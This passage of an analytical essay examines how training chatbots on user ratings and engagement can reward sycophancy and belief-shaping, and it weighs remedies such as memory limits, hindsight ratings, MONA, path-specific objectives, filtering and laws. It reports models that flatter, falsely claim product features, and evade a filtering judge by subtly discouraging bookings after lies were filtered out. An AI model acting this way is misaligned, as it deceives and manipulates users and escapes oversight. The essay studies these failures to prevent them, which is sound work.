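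Fine-tuning also made the models more sycophantic, by 0.50 points on a ten-point scale, and more inclined to act like a friend, by 0.63 points. People tended to give higher ratings to responses with more of either trait. After adjustment for length and the other traits, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher. Multiplying this by the 0.50-point increase suggests that the added sycophancy raised ratings by about 1.1 points. The same calculation gives 2.2 points for more specific answers, so usefulness seems to have mattered more than flattery. These are correlations, and an AI model scored the traits.

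This experiment covers one turn of the loop with real people. Their ratings changed the model's weights, and the changed model was more sycophantic when they used it again. The experiment ended there, so it can't show whether a second round of ratings would have made the model even more sycophantic. It also measured what people liked, but not whether their beliefs changed.

The experiment suggests that ratings can still be useful after a long delay. When participants were shown the descriptions of their ideal AI that they had written in 2023, 92 percent agreed that these still reflected their preferences. However, tastes may be much more stable than a suspicion about a coworker.

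Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant and hold its own conversations with the four models. GPT-4o picked the real participant's favorite 32.3 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. This result is a reason for caution about experiments that replace people with software, as Kleine Buening and colleagues did when they tested personalization.

### One person's beliefs and everyone's

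GPT-4o had five major updates in about a year, or about one every 73 days. A person who has one ten-reply conversation with ChatGPT a day receives about 700 replies between updates. Through the context window, the chatbot can adjust each of those replies to a change in the person's belief, while training can change its responses only at the next update. By then the belief may have faded, as most of GPT-4o's effect on political opinions did within a month in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment.

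Pooling weakens the connection further, since one person's ratings disappear among millions. But pooling makes it easier to detect anything that many people have in common. Suppose replies that encourage a certain belief raise the thumbs-up rate from 80 to 81 percent. Someone who rates all 73 of their conversations gives an estimate of that rate with a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 73) ≈ 4.7 percentage points,

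so a one-point difference is lost in the noise. With a million ratings the standard error is 0.04 points, and the difference is obvious. Training can then favor the encouraging replies for everyone, including people who have never rated anything. If the context shows what kind of person the user is, it can favor them only for the people who like them, as Williams and colleagues' simulations showed.

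Periodic retraining is a poor way to steer one person's beliefs, because the person who gave the rating may have moved on by the time the next version is released. It could be quite a good way to steer a population's beliefs, since other people in the same position will use the new version. But if ratings reflect opinions that people already held, the company is only adapting its model to the public.

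GPT-4o's history may be an example of the complete loop. Some users became convinced that GPT-4o understood them. Fortune (2026) quotes one who wrote that other models could say "I love you" but only GPT-4o had made them feel it. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, which was less validating, and some people complained that they had lost a friend. OpenAI says it took account of feedback from users who preferred GPT-4o's warmth when developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. So a belief the product had encouraged seems to have influenced its later versions, through complaints and human decisions as much as through training.

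Another explanation is that many people may just like a friendly tone, without believing anything odd about the chatbot. OpenAI also made warmth a setting that users can turn up or down, so the feedback didn't impose the same tone on everyone. Nobody has published data on what these users believed before they used GPT-4o, and without that it's impossible to tell how much of the demand for warmth the model created.

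### What companies would have to disclose

Companies have been more open about whether they may use conversations than about how they use them. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had settings that let them train on consumers' chats unless the user opted out. With this permission, a company could use chats to find factual errors, collect realistic prompts for annotators, or reward whatever made people come back, and the setting would look the same to the user.

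OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much weight it gives users' reactions in training. Meta has published its weights for one experiment with Love reactions, but hasn't said which of them, if any, it adopted permanently. Anthropic's research on thumbs-up ratings doesn't show how much they contribute to training Claude. OpenAI has changed its release process since April 2025, so outsiders can't tell how far its practices from that time still apply.

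A few specific disclosures would settle most of this:

1. **The weight of users' reactions in training.** The most useful figure would be the difference in behavior between two versions, one trained with the reactions and one without. A percentage alone could mislead, because a small weight has a large effect when the other signals are indifferent.

2. **The delay.** Companies could publish the typical time between a user's reaction and the release of a model trained on it, and say whether any part of the system, such as a personal code or a model that ranks replies, changes sooner.

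3. **What training scores.** Companies could say whether the reward covers only the next reply or also later visits, and whether the model has the user's profile during training.

4. **How usage metrics affect releases.** This would include the number of candidates, the length of the test, and any cases in which the company rejected the version that people returned to most.

5. **Changes in belief during A/B tests.** Companies already assign users to versions at random. They could ask a sample of volunteers the same questions about their beliefs before and after the test, and publish the differences between versions alongside the differences in ratings and return visits.

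The last of these would be the most informative, because the others cover only how users' reactions affect the model. If the version that changed beliefs most also had the highest ratings or the most return visits, and this pattern held over several releases, the company would have good evidence that it was selecting for influence. If belief change were unrelated to ratings and return visits, training on reactions could still make a chatbot more flattering or more likely to say goodbye, but there would be much less reason to think it was closing a feedback loop over users' beliefs.

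## Design choices that keep the loop from closing

A company can break a feedback loop by removing any one of its parts. It can limit what an assistant observes about a user's beliefs, or stop the effects of past replies from determining which replies come next. Pre-release tests and legal rules can support either approach.

### Remembering less

In a conversation without memory, the product neither reads earlier notes nor writes new ones. What the user believed yesterday reaches the model only if the user brings it up again, which users often do. The woman who suspects her sister can return to the subject in one sentence, and the context window then carries her growing certainty from reply to reply as before. Turning memory off mainly stops a recorded belief from affecting replies when the user hasn't mentioned it, and stops the product from recording which arguments worked.

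How much users lose without memory depends on the task. In an example from OpenAI, a photographer asks what to buy for automatic flash exposure underwater. Without memory, ChatGPT gave a general checklist and left the photographer to work out which parts fit together. With memory, it named a flash trigger made for their camera and housing. The loss may be smaller in personal conversation, since the DeepMind trial found few differences between chatbots with and without memory.

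A company could keep much of the benefit of memory by limiting it to tasks and facts. The camera answer needed only a list of equipment, and OpenAI's other examples needed travel dates and hotel preferences, so none of them needed a record of what the user believes. In the ChatGPT notes that Dash and colleagues collected, only about 6 percent recorded a belief, so a company would lose little by removing those. Removing all psychological information would delete 52 percent of the notes, including many of the preferences that make memory useful.

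A filter for beliefs would have to recognize them, which is hard. GPT-4o agreed with human annotators 93 percent of the time, on average, about which mental states a note described. But high agreement doesn't show that a filter catches beliefs. When only 6 percent of notes contain a belief, a filter that never detected one would still be right about 94 percent of the time. Facts can also reveal beliefs, as a donation to a political party does. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, a model could identify gameable users from their favorite color alone.

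Expiry deletes information after a set time, so an assistant could remember this week's project without keeping a guess about the user from March. A committee analysis from the California State Assembly describes an "ephemeral mode" that permanently deletes conversations within 48 hours. But a wrong guess could survive in a later note after the original has expired if old notes influence new ones, as Dash and colleagues suggest they may. They found that 47 percent of the wording in ChatGPT's notes overlapped with the message that triggered them, and 84 percent overlapped with the user's full history, which included earlier notes.

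### Can users spot an inferred belief?

ChatGPT's memory summary lets users correct or dismiss a belief they notice, and they can ask in a chat for more about a topic. But the summary can leave things out, and a note may not show whether the user stated something or ChatGPT inferred it.

People seem able to judge an inference when they can see its source. Two members of Dash's team compared 50 notes with the conversations behind them, and agreed 99 percent of the time on how well the conversations supported the notes. An ordinary user who reads "User likes Nirvana" doesn't see the conversation behind it, and may accept the note because it sounds about right.

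Review is least useful for beliefs that the chatbot helped to form. If the woman has become convinced that her sister excluded her on purpose, a note saying so will look accurate to her, and she will have no reason to correct it. She can still catch beliefs that the system wrongly attributes to her.

Dated notes on how confident a user is in a belief might help her notice changes. She might stop and think if she saw that she was unsure on May 3 and certain by May 10, after four conversations with the chatbot. However, the notes also record how her beliefs changed after those conversations, which is the feedback a closed loop needs, so the product should show them to her without giving them to the model.

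A company could measure how well review works by adding harmless, slightly wrong inferences to volunteers' summaries and counting how many they correct. Half of the volunteers could get a link from each note to the conversation it came from. This experiment would test whether people notice wrong inferences, but not whether they notice changes in their own beliefs.

### Rewriting the question

Dash and colleagues also propose a tool called Attribution Shield, which acts before ChatGPT saves a note. It predicts what ChatGPT might remember from a message, warns the user about sensitive details, and suggests a version without them. For instance, it would turn a user's statement that they need to quit cannabis into a general question about how to quit. More than 94 percent of the rewritten messages no longer linked the sensitive information to the user.

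The tool protects privacy and doesn't specifically target beliefs. European privacy law treats political opinions and religious beliefs as sensitive, but not a user's suspicion about their sister. An adapted version could change "Why did my sister leave me out on purpose?" to "Why might someone be missing from a family group chat?" The new question contains no belief for the model to agree with. Unlike memory controls, this would work within the current conversation too.

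It would also make answers more generic, which is a loss for someone who wants advice about their own family. The researchers used a similarity score, on which identical texts get 1, to measure how much of the original meaning survived. The average scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.59, depending on the model and method. These scores don't directly measure usefulness, but they don't suggest close paraphrases. The user also has to accept the rewritten question, and people who feel strongly about a belief may be the least willing to remove it from the question.

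### Using ratings to find faults

A company can keep ratings out of the reward signal and still learn from them. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so reviewers could examine disliked replies, identify the fault, and train the model on corrected answers. They would use the ratings only to choose which conversations to examine, and would correct the replies by their own standards.

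Reviewers would have to be free to conclude that the reply was right and the user just didn't like it. If they instead tried to minimize thumbs-down marks, the model would again learn to agree with people. Reviewers would also need to check a sample of conversations with thumbs-up marks, because a search for complaints misses successful deception. Claude conversations in which users appeared to adopt a false belief got more thumbs-up marks than average.

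A company that stops training on user ratings loses useful information. In the PRISM-X experiment, training on ratings made replies more specific as well as more sycophantic, and the extra detail seemed to matter more to users. The company therefore needs another way to learn what people find helpful. It also has to watch its A/B tests, where it may still use ratings to choose which version to release.

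### Rating advice after the consequences

People often rate advice before they know whether it was any good, so a chatbot can earn a better rating by making them too optimistic. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried to remove this incentive by asking for the rating later. They used a language model to simulate the consequences of the advice, because waiting for real ones would be slow and sometimes harmful.

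Their main test was an online shop in which the chatbot could see every product's features and the customer couldn't. Each simulated customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The customer asked the chatbot about three options, bought one or none, and then learned whether the purchase met the requirement. The researchers scored buying nothing as 0 and buying an unsuitable product as −1. The score for buying a suitable product was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

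Training Llama-2-7B on ratings given before the outcome raised satisfaction, but the real value to customers fell below zero. In one example, the model claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. A model trained on ratings given after the outcome said truthfully that none of the options had it.

The team then had 200 people shop with versions of Llama-3-8B trained in these two ways:

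| Outcome | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterward (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Hindsight training greatly reduced regret and barely lowered immediate satisfaction. An immediate rating depends on what the customer expects to happen, which the chatbot can influence. The simulator can predict the outcome without seeing the chatbot's reply, so although its predictions may be wrong, the chatbot can't bias them in its own favor.

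The method works better for claims about products than for suspicions about people. A buyer can check whether a television has 8K resolution once it arrives, but no comparable event will reveal what the woman's sister intended. The user's preferences may also change before the later rating. In the earlier two-turn example, the investor gave a higher rating on the second day, after being talked into trading, so a delay would have rewarded the persuasion. Liang and colleagues assume that the user's preferences are fixed, so their analysis excludes this problem.

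Hindsight is therefore most useful against false beliefs that events soon correct. It may do little for beliefs that come with an explanation for every setback. Hindsight training only slightly improved the original Llama-3-8B's score on a general sycophancy test, from 0.685 to 0.667 (lower is better).

### Shortening the training horizon

Another option is to stop training from rewarding delayed effects at all. *MONA* (2025) proposes scoring each action by

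immediate reward + an overseer's approval,

where the approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer can look ahead, but training never rewards the model for what actually happens later. Irritating a user today to get a better rating tomorrow then gains the model nothing, unless the overseer thinks it's a good idea. In three test settings, which included language-model tasks and a simple grid world, the method reduced multi-step reward hacking, meaning sequences of actions that raise the score in ways the designers didn't intend.

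Even the shortest horizon doesn't stop immediate flattery, because the user's approval arrives in the same step as the flattering reply. In Williams and colleagues' therapy setting, each conversation ended after a single reply, and the model still learned to encourage bad habits. *MONA* presents its method as a trade-off that reduces multi-step reward hacking but leaves the single-step kind, which the paper describes as easier to address.

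The overseer could also help by penalizing flattery. If users rate flattery 0.8 and candid advice 0.6, a penalty above 0.2 gives candid advice the higher score. But the overseer has to recognize the flattery, which people often fail to do.

A short horizon can also prevent a model from discovering good methods that take time to work. A language tutor might let a learner struggle with a sentence today because the learner will remember it better next week. A model trained on next week's results could discover that method, but a model trained with a short horizon can discover it only if the overseer already expects it to work. A short horizon also fails as a safeguard if the company chooses which models to release based on return visits, since these can reflect weeks of conversation.

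### Giving no credit for changed beliefs

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, cut a particular cause of reward and leave the horizon alone. Applied to a chatbot, their causal diagram could contain two routes:

- reply → user's belief → rating
- reply → quality of the help → rating

Ordinary training rewards a reply for its effects along both routes. A path-specific objective counts only the effect through the quality of the help. It does this by estimating what the user would have believed after some default reply, and then scoring the actual reply as if the user believed that:

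score = U( a, Z_default ).

Here *a* is the actual reply, *U* is the total rating, and *Z_default* is the belief after the default reply. Since *Z_default* doesn't depend on *a*, the model can't raise its score by changing the belief. In the two-turn example, the persuaded investor's second rating of 0.9 would be replaced by the 0.5 that an unpersuaded investor gives. Persuasion would then score 1.0 in total, less than the 1.2 for honest advice.

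Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The path-specific agent takes the long way, because training scores the short way as if the person were still standing there. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent does take the short way. A chatbot trained this way could likewise adapt to a belief that changed for other reasons, but it would have no incentive to change the belief or to keep it fixed.

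Another test of path-specific objectives used a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever the recommender showed them. The method slowed this drift in their interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15 percent to the training time.

Users' interests still drifted, though, and they did so even under random recommendations, because exposure alone was enough to change them. A chatbot with no incentive to shape beliefs can still shape them by accident, so the method is safe only if accidental influence does little harm. Farquhar and colleagues say this is hard to prove. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly robust because people encounter influences from many directions, but that reason applies much less to someone who talks to a chatbot all night and hears from nobody else.

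The method would be difficult to apply to a real assistant because the company would need to know what a user believes and estimate what they would have believed after a reply they never received. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that beliefs are hard to observe, and that experiments generally can't identify these effects over more than one step without further assumptions. This safeguard could therefore require the company to monitor users' beliefs in more detail.

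It could also remove the reward for teaching. A good explanation often earns its rating by correcting a false belief, and a math tutor would get no credit for that if the diagram cut every route through beliefs. The company would have to choose which beliefs to protect, perhaps political opinions but not beliefs about fractions. Flattery could still be rewarded if it raises ratings by improving the user's mood and the diagram marks only beliefs as off limits.

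### Filtering the training data

A company might train on ratings but try to remove the harmful lessons. Williams and colleagues tested two ways of doing this in simulations.

The first fix tried, mixing examples from two public safety datasets into the training data, did little to reduce harmful behavior in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up 75 percent of the training examples. But it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, so a company relying on those tests would have thought the problem was getting better.

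The other approach used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training. The team tried a general question about harm, a list of written principles, and a five-point scale with a strict cutoff. They also used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harmful behavior, but no version was consistently best, and combining their strengths didn't reliably help.

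In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings. The model instead learned to discourage users from booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The judge was worse at detecting this than at detecting the lies. It was much better at spotting harm in the therapy and political conversations, but even there the model could learn harmful behavior from borderline examples the judge let through.

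Filtering changes which harmful behavior training rewards. Suppose a judge catches 95 percent of outright lies and 20 percent of subtle attempts to discourage a booking, and the two are equally common among highly rated conversations. After filtering, subtle discouragement makes up 94 percent of the remaining harmful examples. Each further round of training then favors the harmful behavior the judge is least likely to catch. Filtering can also waste data, because the judge rejected a large share of the conversations in most of the settings.

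### Tests that can stop a release

After the April 2025 ChatGPT update, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good and the evidence against a version was only qualitative. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a version early.

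These changes address the original failure, in which OpenAI let favorable user data outweigh testers' doubts. But the post gives no sycophancy score that would block a release, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI has kept that promise. The later evidence is mixed. GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o, and Jain and colleagues found that a memory profile didn't significantly increase GPT 5.1's agreement with users. Yet in October 2025 OpenAI still had a growth target for daily users, and Meta's character team has continued to judge new versions by engagement.

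Usage metrics do less damage if a company looks at them last. In the earlier example, choosing the candidate with the highest return rate out of five gave a winner 0.35 standard deviations more sycophantic than average. If the company first uses a perfect test of sycophancy to reject the two worst candidates, the winner will be about 0.4 standard deviations less sycophantic than average. If test scores correlate at only 0.5 with real sycophancy, the winner will be about average, which is still better than with no test.

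The company could also use return rates only as a warning, investigating a sharp fall but not rewarding a rise. It would then lose some information about what users like. Tests that can block a release also delay useful improvements and may reject a version that is merely friendly.

Williams and colleagues' targeted models passed standard sycophancy tests, so a release test should also include realistic user profiles. The researchers recommend inspecting replies to the kinds of prompts used in training, which usually only the company can do.

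### Following people over time

A reply can look fine by itself and still be part of a harmful pattern. Li and colleagues therefore recommend testing whole conversation histories while varying the memory settings, the order in which users reveal things, and the time between sessions. A tester could check whether an assistant becomes more certain about an unresolved question over several weeks, or uses a fear that a user mentioned during a breakup to influence a purchase.

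Simulated users can reveal such behavior, but testing whether it changes beliefs requires real people. Li and colleagues cite a three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues in which repeated conversations with a sycophantic AI affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real-world social interactions. A company could run a similar trial before releasing a new memory system and also measure how certain participants are of specific beliefs.

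In the month-long study by OpenAI and MIT, heavy use went along with worse outcomes, but the conditions to which the researchers randomly assigned people made no significant difference.

Once a product is in use, the response should fit the problem. Li and colleagues suggest that an assistant could ask the user to confirm an old assumption, or ask permission before carrying personal information into an unrelated subject. They caution against having the assistant confront users automatically, since opposing views don't always help. They also warn that watching for harmful patterns can turn into surveillance, because it requires sensitive histories. Consent, short retention and narrow access would reduce that risk, but some slow changes would go unnoticed.

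### What the law restricts

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since February 2025. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior, if this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also prohibits AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, with a similar threshold for harm.

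A chatbot that deceived people into ruinous investments could well fall under this rule. Ordinary flattery probably wouldn't, and neither would changing someone's beliefs without causing harmful behavior. Article 5 doesn't prohibit memory, training on ratings or engagement optimization as such.

Twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*). Only the New York, California and Hawaii laws are in force in December 2026, and the rest take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to disclose that the user is talking to an AI and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Ten add duties for minors, which generally include reasonable measures against emotional manipulation and against features that maximize engagement, such as points or rewards. New York's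 current law has no such duties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes California's law as focused on transparency and youth safety. That law also lets injured people sue.

New York has since gone much further. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law on October 28 that takes effect on January 1, 2027, as reported by Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. The text, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), covers several parts of the loop. Unless a company has established that a user is an adult, its chatbot may not:

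- flatter the user or be sycophantic;
- use health information or personal matters that it learned more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session;
- optimize engagement in ways that override its safety guardrails.

The memory rule would stop a chatbot from bringing up today a suspicion the user voiced about their family last week. It would also make a teenager with a peanut allergy mention the allergy every time they asked for a recipe. The rule would not prevent escalation within one long conversation, but the ban on sycophancy would still apply there.

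That ban may be hard to apply. *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the law doesn't define flattery, and that lawmakers removed wording from an earlier draft that limited the ban to flattery that took priority over safety. Calling a question smart might therefore count as flattery. The article also notes that adults may have to prove their age to get the unrestricted version. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that an earlier draft would cover tutoring and accessibility tools. The final text exempts some narrow tools, but only if they can't respond on other topics.

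Violations can cost up to $25,000 each, and a court can order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The law can therefore affect training in some cases, although it has no general rule about using ratings as a reward.

California's governor signed a similar measure, known as Adam's Law, in September 2026. California statutes normally take effect no earlier than the following January. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that companies must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections for minors. A California State Senate press release from before the signing described default limits on persistent memory that only a parent could change, and liability for failing to take reasonable measures against excessive praise or flattery.

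An early draft defined "sycophantic" as validating a user's preferences or desires when the primary purpose or effect is to optimize engagement, according to a California State Assembly analysis. That definition would fit the feedback loop more closely than a ban on flattery, because it links flattery to how much people use the product. It could also be harder to enforce, because regulators would need evidence of the company's purpose or the effect on engagement, as well as a flattering reply.

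### The choices side by side

| Design choice | What it cuts | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations without memory, or expiry | Observation across sessions | Experiments in which stored beliefs changed replies | The user can bring the belief up again |
| Memory for tasks and facts only | Recorded beliefs | Few of ChatGPT's notes contained beliefs | Facts can reveal beliefs |
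| User review | Wrongly inferred beliefs | People can judge notes when they see the source | A belief the chatbot shaped looks accurate |
| Attribution Shield | Observation, even in the current conversation | Over 94% of rewrites hid the link to the user | More generic answers |
| Ratings as fault reports | Reward for approval | Mainly an argument | Deceived users rarely complain |
| Hindsight ratings | Reward for false optimism | Regret fell from 64% to 23% in a shopping study | Many beliefs never meet a clear outcome |
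| Short training horizon | Reward for delayed effects | Less multi-step reward hacking in three test settings | Immediate flattery still pays |
| Path-specific objectives | Reward for changing beliefs | Slower drift in a simulated recommender | Accidental influence remains |
| Filtering by a model judge | Harmful training examples | Mixed results in simulations | Subtler harm gets through |
| Sycophancy tests before release | Selection of harmful versions | The failure of a process without them | Targeted behavior can pass |
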